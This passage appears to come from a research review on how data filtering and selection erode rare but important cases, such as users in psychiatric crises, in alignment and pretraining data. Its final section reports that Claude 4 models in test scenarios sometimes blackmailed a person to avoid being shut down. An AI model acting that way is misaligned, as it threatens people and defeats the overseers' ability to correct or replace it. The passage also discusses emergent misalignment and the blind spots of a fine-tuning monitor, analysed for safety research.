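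The theory does not settle what to do with rare emergencies. It assumes normally distributed features and two classes, and it defines difficulty as closeness to a boundary, not rarity. Its recommendations for both easy and hard examples also depend on a nearly perfect filter. A filter that can't tell a manic user from an enthusiastic one is far from perfect on these emergencies, however well it does on other conversations.

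### Keeping and flipping by agreement

Another approach is to check each recorded preference against other judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this method to reduce 40 million public preference pairs to 26 million. The large-scale filter works as follows:

1. Train one reward model only on pairs that people have carefully verified. Train another on pairs that language models have labeled, using similar human-verified pairs as a guide.
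2. Keep a pair if its recorded preference agrees with the human-verified reward model and with either the other reward model or a group of language models that act as judges.
3. Set the remaining pairs aside. In an experimental version, swap the preferred and rejected responses in pairs from this discarded pool and add them back.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement, while adding filtered pairs brought steady gains. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the final data averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and 88.6 once the researchers added flipped pairs.

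The researchers then asked people to judge random samples. People agreed with the recorded preference for 86% of the kept pairs and with the reversed preference for 92% of the flipped ones. When two older reward models filtered the pairs together, the figures were 71% and 60%. Agreement of 86% is high for this kind of judgment. In a separate check, people working without language-model tools matched the verified labels for 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

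Common safety judgments do not seem to have worsened either. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the new reward model scored 96.7% without flipped pairs and 97.3% with them, compared with 93.3% for an earlier model of the same size from the same team.

These averages are little help in judging the filter on rare cases, because the researchers did not break them down by type of conversation. Suppose the filter flips a million pairs, of which 1,000 involve manic users, and is wrong about all 1,000. Overall agreement would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a random sample of 1,000 flipped pairs would contain about one that involves a manic user.

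Wrongly flipping a pair does more damage than deleting it. Deleting the lithium pair only deprives the model of an example, while flipping it teaches the model to prefer the polished letter that ignores the user's condition. Agreement is also a risky test when all the judges may make the same mistake, since two reward models trained mainly on ordinary requests can easily agree on the wrong answer to an unusual one.

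Human review only partly solves the problem. In the first stage of the project, annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair if they could not tell which response was better. An annotator without medical training might well be unsure about the user who stopped taking lithium. Liu and colleagues put the cost of an annotation at $0.10 to $0.70, so reviewing all 14 million pairs that the filter set aside would cost between $1.4 million and $9.8 million, and more with clinicians. A developer would need to narrow the set first, for example to conversations related to safety.

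### What quality filters do in pretraining

Developers have more experience filtering pretraining text, usually with a classifier that compares each page to a trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined why this works. They trained 350-million-parameter models on the highest-scoring part of a large web collection and varied how much they kept. With most of the trusted collections they tried, stricter filters improved accuracy on school science questions.

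The models often did not become better at predicting the trusted collection, although they should also have improved at this if the filter worked by finding text like that collection. As the filter became stricter, error on the trusted text usually fell at first and then rose, and for two collections the strictest filters gave a higher error than no filter.

The reason is that the score rises with a page's importance weight when the trusted collection is the target. A page can be typical of the trusted collection and still score low because it also looks like ordinary web text. The researchers divided one trusted collection into ten bands by score. Stricter filtering steadily reduced error on the top band but sharply increased it on the bottom one. They conclude that quality filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and advise against using them to pick out a tiny ideal subset.

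Dropping the low-scoring trusted text improved the benchmark results. In one experiment, the researchers used the filter to build a trusted collection large enough to train on. Training on it directly gave 50.1% accuracy, and using it as the reference for another round of filtering gave 53.8%. But the filter scored pages by style and subject, and it rejected text that the developer had already chosen as good. A quality filter could likewise reject a good response to a manic user just because the conversation around it looks ordinary.

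Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that high quality scores do not guarantee that data is safe to train on.

Large models may not need quality filters for pretraining. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over each version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest error.

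Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. One of the larger models, with 330 million parameters, eventually did better with this added text than with the real text alone, even when there was up to several times as much shuffled text as real text. They estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations of compute. That is far more than developers are known to have used for any model, so filters still make sense in practice. The study measured how well models predict text, not how safely they behave.

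Developers still need to filter alignment data. A large model can easily recognize shuffled words as a different kind of text, so they need not affect how it handles normal sentences. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false content could do harm if it looks identical to high-quality text, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A mislabeled preference pair is close to that case, because both responses may be fluent and only the label is wrong. This may be why unfiltered web text helped Mohri and colleagues' larger models, while 12 million unfiltered preference pairs barely improved the reward model that Liu and colleagues trained.

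## What selection does to the tail of a dataset

Whether selection raises or lowers a rare case's share of the dataset depends on the target sample, the number of duplicates and the filter. The first premise is that selection usually removes rare cases at a higher rate than common ones. Researchers have tested this mostly on photographs and web pages, whose classes or subjects are easy to count, with mixed results.

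### Three measures of coverage

The most direct measure is the share of each stratum that the method keeps. If stratum $g$ has $N_g$ examples in the pool and $n_g$ in the subset, this share is $n_g/N_g$, which a developer can compare with the share kept from the whole pool. Selecting 10,000 examples from the pool of 100,000 conversations keeps 10% overall. A method that keeps 2 of the 100 conversations with manic users retains them at a fifth of that rate.

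This measure is noisy for small strata. A random draw would keep between 5 and 16 of the 100 about 95% of the time, so a count of 6 could easily be due to chance. The measure also requires someone to label the stratum first. It counts ten rewordings of one conversation the same as ten different conversations.

Worst-class accuracy measures the trained model instead of the data. The developer measures the model's accuracy $r_k$ on each class $k$ and reports the lowest value, $\min_k r_k$. This can reveal damage that the counts do not show. But every class needs enough test examples, because with only 20, a single mistake changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. The measure also excludes all classes except the worst and counts harmless and fatal errors equally.

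The third measure, entropy, needs no named groups. The developer sorts the subset into clusters, which an algorithm can find, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the subset in cluster $c$. With 26 clusters, $H$ is 4.70 bits if all are the same size and 0 if one cluster contains everything. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this capability entropy when the clusters represent skills such as mathematics or coding.

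Entropy is a poor way to detect the loss of rare cases because each cluster contributes to it roughly in proportion to its size. If a dataset has an entropy of 4.300 bits and loses a cluster that made up 0.1% of it, the entropy falls to 4.293. If the common clusters also became slightly more equal in size, the loss would not show up in the entropy at all.

### A high average with missing classes

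The clearest measurements come from image models. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compares six ways of pruning a labeled dataset, which means removing the least useful examples. All except random pruning first train a preliminary network on the full dataset.

| Method | Images it keeps |
|---|---|
| EL2N | Those whose predicted label probabilities are farthest from the correct answer early in training |
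| GraNd | Those with the largest gradients early in training |
| Forgetting | Those that the network most often learns and then gets wrong again |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | Those for which the probability of the correct label fluctuates most during training |
| CoreSet | Those that together best cover the network's feature space |
| Random | A random subset |

No method was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Dynamic Uncertainty arguably had the best average accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. When it kept 10% of the data, it removed entire classes. Random selection would almost never do this, because it would keep about 50 of the 500 training images in each class. Dynamic Uncertainty also had high average accuracy and poor worst-class accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

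The averages could look good because each class is only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set. A network that fails completely on one class loses at most one percentage point of average accuracy, and it can make up for that by improving slightly on the other 99 classes.

At small budgets, Dynamic Uncertainty cut most heavily into the classes that were difficult for a network trained on all the data. One plausible reason is that if the network never learns a class, the probability it assigns to the correct label stays low and barely fluctuates during training, so the method scores those images as uninformative.

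Other methods tended to do the opposite. Forgetting removed more images from easy classes than from difficult ones, and its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell below that of random pruning only when it removed more than 60% of the data. EL2N and GraNd had relatively small gaps between classes. Even so, most methods improved performance on the worst class little or not at all compared with training on the full dataset.

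These results support part of the first premise, because they show that selection can eliminate a whole kind of case while the average looks excellent. They are also relevant to the fourth premise, that ordinary evaluation does not reveal the loss. But all CIFAR-100 classes are the same size, so the missing classes were difficult rather than rare. A rare emergency would be at similar risk only if it were also difficult for the model.

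### Why the class proportions matter

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small example to show how the mix of classes determines which class suffers. Each example is a single number $x$. Class 0 follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_0 = -1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, and class 1 follows a wider one with mean $\mu_1 = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1 = 1$. A classifier picks a boundary $t$ and assigns everything above it to class 1. It gets class 0 wrong above the boundary and class 1 wrong below it, so the error rates are

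$$\text{error}_0 = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{error}_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{t - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If the classes are equally common, the boundary with the lowest average error is at about −0.17. The errors there are 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one, an average of about 8.5%. Moving the boundary to the left helps the wide class and hurts the narrow one. The worst-class error is lowest where the two errors are equal, which happens when the boundary is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

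$$\frac{t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0} = \frac{\mu_1 - t}{\sigma_1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\mu_0\sigma_1 + \mu_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

Both means are then 4/3 standard deviations away, and both errors are 9.1%. The worst class's error falls by 3 percentage points, and the average error rises by about 0.6 points.

Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it will not choose this boundary on balanced data. The developer can change the class proportions until it does. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the shares of the two classes in the training set. Moving the boundary slightly to the right removes errors on class 0 in proportion to $\phi_0 f_0(t)$ and adds errors on class 1 in proportion to $\phi_1 f_1(t)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the heights of the bell curves. The average error is lowest where these balance:

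$$\frac{\phi_0}{\sigma_0}\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)^2} = \frac{\phi_1}{\sigma_1}\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)^2}$$

At $t = -1/3$ both exponents are equal, so the exponentials cancel and leave

$$\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The training set should therefore be one third class 0 and two thirds class 1. A developer who has 200 examples of each and wants to keep 200 in total would keep about 67 of the narrow class and 133 of the wide one. (The result requires the two means to be far enough apart, which they are here.)

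The right class proportions are not enough by themselves, because it also matters which examples are removed. The researchers also analyzed a method that removes the examples closest to each class's mean, on the theory that these are the easiest. To halve this dataset, it would remove about 64% of the narrow class and 36% of the wide one, which leaves almost exactly the recommended mix. Yet the best boundary for the remaining data stays near −0.17, and the errors stay near 4.8% and 12.1%, because the method removes examples only from the middle of each class and so doesn't change the balance near the boundary. Random removal in the same proportions would give errors of about 8.3% and 9.5%.

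A table of shares retained would be identical for these two subsets. Likewise, an auditor who found that a filter had kept 10 of the 100 conversations with manic users would not know whether those 10 were typical or the strangest.

### Keeping more of the difficult classes

The spread of a class is hard to measure in a large network's features, so Vysogorets and colleagues use its error rate as a substitute. Their method, DRoP, keeps a share $d_k$ of each class and chooses at random within the class:

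$$d_k = d\,\frac{1 - r_k}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1 - r_k)$$

Here $d$ is the share of the dataset to keep, $N_k$ is the size of class $k$, $N$ is the size of the dataset, and $r_k$ is the preliminary network's accuracy on class $k$. If a class has fewer examples than the formula assigns it, the method keeps all of them and divides the remaining budget among the other classes.

Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with all the data to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Training on the full dataset with a loss weighted by class error raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Using that weighted loss on a subset chosen by EL2N also did worse than applying DRoP's quotas to EL2N.

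More surprisingly, training the preliminary network with the weighted loss and then selecting with EL2N produced one of the largest gaps between classes in the study. A network that handles difficult classes better makes smaller errors on them, so EL2N probably discarded more of their images.

DRoP would strongly protect the rare group in the 100,000 conversations. If the model mishandles 20% of conversations with manic users and 2% of the rest, the invented figures from the first section, $Z$ is 0.02018. The method keeps $0.1 \times 0.2 / 0.02018$, or 99%, of the rare conversations and 9.9% of the others, whereas a random draw would keep 10% of each.

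Like group DRO, the method needs the rare conversations to be labeled, and it also needs enough separate ones to estimate the 20%. Without labels, the rare conversations share a quota with the writing requests, and about 10 of the 100 survive. A group with many wrong labels would also look difficult and receive a large quota.

The experiments also used data much less unbalanced than the example, where common conversations outnumber rare ones by 999 to 1. In tests on deliberately unbalanced data, the largest class was at most 20 times the size of the smallest, and DRoP consistently beat EL2N on both average and worst-class results. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used to test group weighting, DRoP improved worst-group accuracy. But average accuracy dropped sharply when the subset was 40% of the data or less, because the quotas had removed so many of the common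 cases.

### What filters remove from web text

Text filters rarely come with a record of what they discard. *CuraWeb* is an exception. Its developers labeled web pages by subject before filtering them, using 26 broad domains and 105 narrower categories, so they could follow each domain through every stage of filtering.

The first stage applies simple rules. With standard thresholds, the rules would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion pages, or about a third. One rule, meant to catch garbled text, rejects pages with too low a proportion of letters, but it also rejects pages full of formulas. The team loosened or dropped eight rules and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. The new version kept 34.2 billion pages, and no broad domain lost much of its share.

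A filter can remove good material that its designers did not have in mind. The original rules include a threshold that works on general web text but removes good mathematics pages along with bad ones. A similar mistake with messages from people in a psychiatric crisis would be much harder to notice.

The second stage, a model that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, removed about 32% of the remaining pages. The small domains Religion and Apparel were barely affected, while Adult, Online Communities, Games and Reference lost much more than average, so selection does not always hurt small groups. The main reason for rejection was bad formatting, such as broken sentences, garbled text or excessive noise.

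This is good evidence against the first premise in its general form, since a filter can keep almost all of a small domain whose pages are cleanly written. It is less reassuring about emergencies. A person in a manic episode may write in fragments and jump between subjects, and a filter that penalizes incoherence could reject the conversation because of the signs that make it valuable. Domain counts would not reveal this, because the Health domain could keep its share while losing every such page.

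Semantic deduplication had a less even effect. It cut the corpus from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion pages, and the share on science, technology and mathematics fell from 25.1% to 19.5%. These figures imply that it removed about 37% of such pages but only 13% of the rest. This difference is larger than the small demographic shifts that Slyman and colleagues measured after deduplicating photographs.

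Many of the lost pages were probably true duplicates, such as tax calculators that differ only in the rate. But specialized pages also share much of their terminology, so an embedding model gives different pages similar embeddings. GPT-4o classified 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more as non-duplicates. The team's voting method reduced this share to 28%, so it probably still removed some distinct technical pages.

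Later stages more than reversed the loss. The team favored pages with high educational and practical value, and science, technology and mathematics made up 33.6% of the final corpus. Auditing a single stage can therefore give a misleading picture of the dataset a model trains on.

The team also compared the entropy of its corpus with that of unfiltered Common Crawl and four other filtered collections. The last column gives the average score on ten tests for 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 200 billion tokens from one of the filtered collections.

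| Dataset | Entropy over 26 domains | Entropy over 105 categories | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 5.917 | – |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 6.148 | 45.73% |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 6.122 | 46.25% |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 6.075 | 48.07% |
| Dolma 3 | 4.086 | 6.034 | 45.30% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 5.477 | 44.26% |

FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for educational value, is the narrowest of the collections. Its three largest domains make up 48.2% of its pages, compared with 26.5% for CuraWeb. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave the best score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, but only 28.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Training on CuraWeb gave 47.2% on MMLU. The collections differ in many ways besides breadth, so narrow selection may explain only part of this gap.

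The table also shows how much entropy depends on the choice of clusters. Common Crawl is the most evenly spread over the 26 broad domains, but four of the five filtered collections are more evenly spread than Common Crawl over the 105 narrower categories. Higher entropy also doesn't reliably mean a better model, since Nemotron-CC has the highest entropy of the filtered collections but only the third-best score.

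### Selection over several stages

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages, for example on general instructions, then mathematics, then safety. Yang and colleagues argue that a subset can be an excellent choice for the current stage and still make the next one harder. If training on a subset moves the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta\,\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the subset's average gradient and $\eta$ is a small step size, the loss on the next stage becomes approximately

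$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \bar g,\ \nabla L_{\text{next}}(\theta)\rangle$$

Two subsets can improve the current task equally and still differ in the second term, which measures how much the update helps with the next task. A subset of only polished letters might teach letter writing as well as a mixed one but do nothing to prepare the model to recognize distress. The argument holds for small steps, but it does not establish how large the effect is in practice.

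The paper's experimental scores do not settle that. Yang and colleagues describe the model only as an open one in the 8-billion-parameter class, list "candidate" datasets without confirming which they used, and refer to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and an "intended implementation". (LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters.) They never call the experiments simulations, but they don't document real training runs either, so the scores can't be used as measurements of how selection affects language models.

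### Selecting from a model's own output

The risk to the tail is greater when developers generate new training data with a model, filter it, train on the result, and repeat. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study what happens when the reference for the filter covers only part of the real data. Their example is a hospital that can check synthetic records only against its own patients. The mathematical model works as follows:

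1. Fit a normal distribution to all the data in the pool.
2. Generate new examples from it.
3. Keep a fixed fraction of them, those closest to a target that represents the partial reference.
4. Add these to the pool without deleting anything older, and return to step 1.

Without the third step, this process is almost harmless. Earlier work proved that if each round adds 200 examples, the pool keeps about 99% of its original variance on average, however many rounds there are. Qiao and colleagues prove that with selection, the variance shrinks toward zero and the mean moves to the target, even though the pool still contains all the old data.

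A simplified case with one variable shows why. Let every round add as many examples as the original dataset had, so that the new batch in round $t$ makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the pool. If the target is at the center and the selected batch has only $(1-\psi)$ times the pool's variance, then

$$v_t = v_{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{\psi}{t+1}\right), \qquad \text{so } v_t \text{ falls roughly in proportion to } t^{-\psi}$$

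This is a power law, so the variance falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the filter keeps the half of the examples closest to the center, $\psi$ is about 0.86, and the pool's variance falls to 14% of its original value after 10 rounds and to 2% after 100. The original examples remain in the pool but make up a shrinking share of it. If nothing like the 100 conversations with manic users passed the filter for 10 rounds, their share would fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

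The proof depends on strong assumptions: the data follows a normal distribution, the target never changes, the process starts near the target and stays there, and no new real data arrives. These assumptions would not all hold for a developer who added new user conversations every round or updated the target sample.

Qiao and colleagues also ran experiments with image generators. They left the original training images out of the pool and used them only as references, so these experiments do not test whether keeping old data helps. When the reference contained only airplanes and the filter kept the images closest to the reference's center, the generated images rapidly became less varied.

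Less extreme references gave mixed results. The table shows the generator's recall after 10 rounds of selection with skewed references. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator still covers.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the reference's center | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
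| Closest to cluster centers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Scored against several references | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three standard methods covered less than random selection on CIFAR-10, as the theory suggests, but much more than random selection on faces. The researchers' explanation is that faces share so much structure that even a skewed reference is a useful guide to what a good image looks like. The last row shows one of their own methods, which lets several parties score each image without sharing their raw data. It did best on all three datasets, which supports the view that the gaps in the reference cause much of the damage.

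### What counts as model collapse

Qiao and colleagues describe their result as model collapse, a term that researchers use in incompatible ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern an increase in a model's average error on real data, which may be an increase of any size, a catastrophic one or one without limit. One concerns a change in how much extra data helps. The other four concern what the model generates: the variance of its output may shrink to zero, distinct types of example may disappear or blend together, rare examples may vanish, or the model may invent things that never occur in real data.

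Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while others concluded from the same graph that there was no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

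Qiao and colleagues use the definition based on shrinking variance, which does not directly measure the loss of rare cases. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data and lies three standard deviations from the mean, it contributes only about 0.9% of the variance, so it could vanish without a noticeable drop in variance. Variance could also shrink because common examples become more alike, even while a few emergencies remain.

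Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly rely on an unrealistic setup in which developers delete all existing data after each round. Even under that setup, they calculate using a simple model that total collapse would take trillions of rounds if each round used as much text as the web contains. But they expect models to lose some real tail data, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

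They base this forecast on pretraining on the whole web, where new data is added to old. Qiao and colleagues' theorem shows that this accumulation offers less protection if every new batch must resemble a narrow reference. That could be more true of alignment data than of web text, because a developer may generate most of a pool with one model and filter it against a target sample of a few hundred conversations.

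## Whether models handle rare cases they were not trained on

The third premise, that a model handles a rare case worse when it trains without it, may not hold. If selection removes all 100 conversations with manic users, the model still has what it learned in pretraining and perhaps hundreds of other conversations about illness, distress and risky decisions, which may be enough. For example, a model that has learned to ask a grieving user about sleep may also ask a user who has stopped taking lithium.

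To respond well to the user with the resignation letter, a model needs the knowledge that stopping lithium can bring on mania. It also has to pick out the remark about lithium in a conversation about something else and give it priority over the letter. The knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so selecting alignment data is unlikely to remove it. Alignment data mainly teaches the model what to look out for and what to prioritize, and it is unclear how well a model can learn these from other cases.

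Even good transfer to rare cases may not be enough. Using the invented figures from the first section, if losing the examples raised the failure rate on conversations with manic users from 20% to only 22%, the extra harm would equal the harm from all the recipe errors combined.

### Harm categories left out of training

One way to measure transfer is to remove a whole category from the training data and test on it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with a guardrail, a small classifier that labels a user's prompt as safe or unsafe before the language model answers it. They trained one version on WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts unsafe prompts by topic. They trained a second version after deleting every training example on four randomly chosen topics. The table gives each version's F1 score on test prompts about those four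 topics.

| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier did about as well without any examples on three of the topics, but much worse on copyright. If every test prompt on a topic is unsafe, as the dataset's labeling suggests, it caught about 77% of the copyright prompts with copyright examples and about 45% without them, so the share it missed more than doubled. Islam and Surdeanu call the lower score reasonable for an unseen topic.

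A plausible explanation is that some of the remaining data closely resembled the first three topics. For example, the classifier still trained on prompts about causing harm through misinformation, which must look a lot like prompts about disinformation campaigns. A request for the full text of a recent novel resembles fewer of the remaining prompts, and nothing in its wording sounds dangerous.

In this respect, the resignation letter is more like the novel than like a request for help with a stabbing. WildGuardMix has a topic for mental-health crises, and the classifier scored 94.4 on it, but it was not one of the four topics that Islam and Surdeanu withheld.

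Transfer was also weaker when the style of the prompts changed. Islam and Surdeanu tested a larger version of the classifier on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts in which fewer than 7% are unsafe and the harm is often subtle. It scored 78.6 when trained on ToxicChat's own training examples, but 70.0 and 61.7 when trained on two other safety datasets. Different labeling rules may explain part of this drop. Still, it suggests that a model trained on examples of a harm can miss the same harm in a less obvious form.

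Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, ran a similar test on a filter. They consider a company that fine-tunes a safe model on its own data, some of which contains harmful responses. Their method trains two reference models, one on harmful responses and one on useful ones, and gives each token $y$ in the company's data the score

$$S(y) = \log P_{\text{harmful}}(y) - \log P_{\text{useful}}(y)$$

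A token scores high if the harmful model assigns it a high probability and the useful model does not. The method ignores the highest-scoring 10% of tokens during training and keeps the rest, including other tokens from the same responses.

To test transfer, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful model's training data, then added harmful privacy examples to the data the method had to clean. They tested the fine-tuned model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in 11 categories. The share of requests that succeeded was 87.6% without selection and 53.0% with it.

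Li and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that the filter transfers to unseen categories. More than half of the requests still succeeded, and they report no separate score for privacy, so the whole improvement could have come from other categories. They also did not repeat the experiment with a harmful model trained on privacy violations, which would have shown how much worse the filter performed without them.

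Li and colleagues also trained the harmful model on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 harmful examples, and had an AI judge compare each resulting Llama 2 model with one trained on unfiltered data. The judge preferred the filtered model's responses to about 70% of the HEx-PHI requests with 1,300 examples, 56% with 1,000 and 44% with 500, so with 500 the filter was worse than no filter. They fixed this by using the method to find more harmful examples in the company's data and retraining on them. After two rounds, all three versions scored about 74%. A small starting set can therefore be enough if the pool contains many more harmful examples to find, as this one did, with 22,000 harmful pairs.

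### How far narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. The best-known examples are harmful. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice or insecure code may start to recommend dangerous actions when asked ordinary questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, paired each of a set of prompts about extreme sports with a dangerous response and, as a control, a benign one. They then fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 responses of one kind or the other. On a standard set of 72 open-ended questions, the models trained on dangerous responses gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on benign responses.

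If training on 1,000 bad responses about one subject can affect a model's behavior this widely, training on good responses about some emergencies might also improve how it handles others, which would weaken the third premise. But these wider effects are hard to predict. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a dataset of number sequences with sinister associations, which other researchers had designed to cause emergent misalignment, and it had almost no effect. The effect of the 1,000 bad responses also suggests that developers would take a risk by keeping every rare example a filter would remove, because bad responses among them could do damage well beyond their own subject.

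The study's main purpose was to build a monitor that detects this kind of damage. The monitor takes snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and measures how far its internal activity has moved along seven directions, such as honesty and harmlessness. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to predict how often the model will give misaligned answers. If the prediction exceeds 6%, the monitor flags the snapshot as dangerous.

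The researchers then tested whether the monitor could recognize a type of danger missing from its training data. They removed all three datasets of harmful medical, financial and other professional advice, and tested the monitor on 468 snapshots of models trained on those datasets. It missed 7.6% of the 316 dangerous snapshots. When they removed the extreme-sports data as well, it missed 68.0%.

For each model, the table shows how many dangerous snapshots were left in the training data and what share of the dangerous test snapshots the monitor missed.

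| Model | Dangerous examples without the advice data | Missed | Dangerous examples without extreme sports either | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |

The number of dangerous examples seems to have mattered more than their subject. Mistral's 65 remaining examples came from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, yet they were enough to recognize the effects of bad advice. Nghiem and colleagues caution that removing a dataset changes more than the number of dangerous examples, so the shortage may not fully explain the results.

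The 68.0% is also partly an artifact of the method. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it cannot predict a value above the highest in that data. For Gemma and Qwen, no training snapshot was above 6%, so the alarm could never go off. A language model does not have this limit, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would mishandle an unfamiliar emergency.

The pattern is still relevant to selection because rare cases may disappear together. If a top-k cut-off excludes the mania conversations because nothing in the target sample resembles them, it would probably exclude conversations about carbon monoxide poisoning and many other emergencies for the same reason. A model that loses only the mania conversations can still learn from the other emergencies, but it has much less to generalize from if selection removes most kinds at once. Islam and Surdeanu removed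 only four topics, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when most kinds of emergency are missing.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

The strongest evidence that safety training can generalize comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied test scenarios in which Claude acts on its own, using tools such as email, and could reach its goal unethically. In one scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail after learning that they were about to be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair.

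The researchers think the behavior came mainly from a gap in the alignment data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its general alignment data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. The researchers also considered whether some other part of training might have encouraged the behavior, but further safety training reduced it even in an unmodified model, which suggested that the gap was the main cause.

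Researchers suggest that in situations safety training did not cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which may mean its safety training was tied to the name.

This supports the third premise, since the model behaved badly in a kind of situation that a real developer's alignment data lacked. However, the gap was much larger than the loss of 100 conversations, and the researchers do not attribute it to data selection.

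The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each attempted fix, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
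| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt barely helped, although every example showed the AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests. The advice conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only talks it through with them, worked far better even though they don't resemble the tests. The quality of the responses was crucial, and Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

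The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in a separate automated audit, where training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

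In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat examples also made training slightly more effective on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

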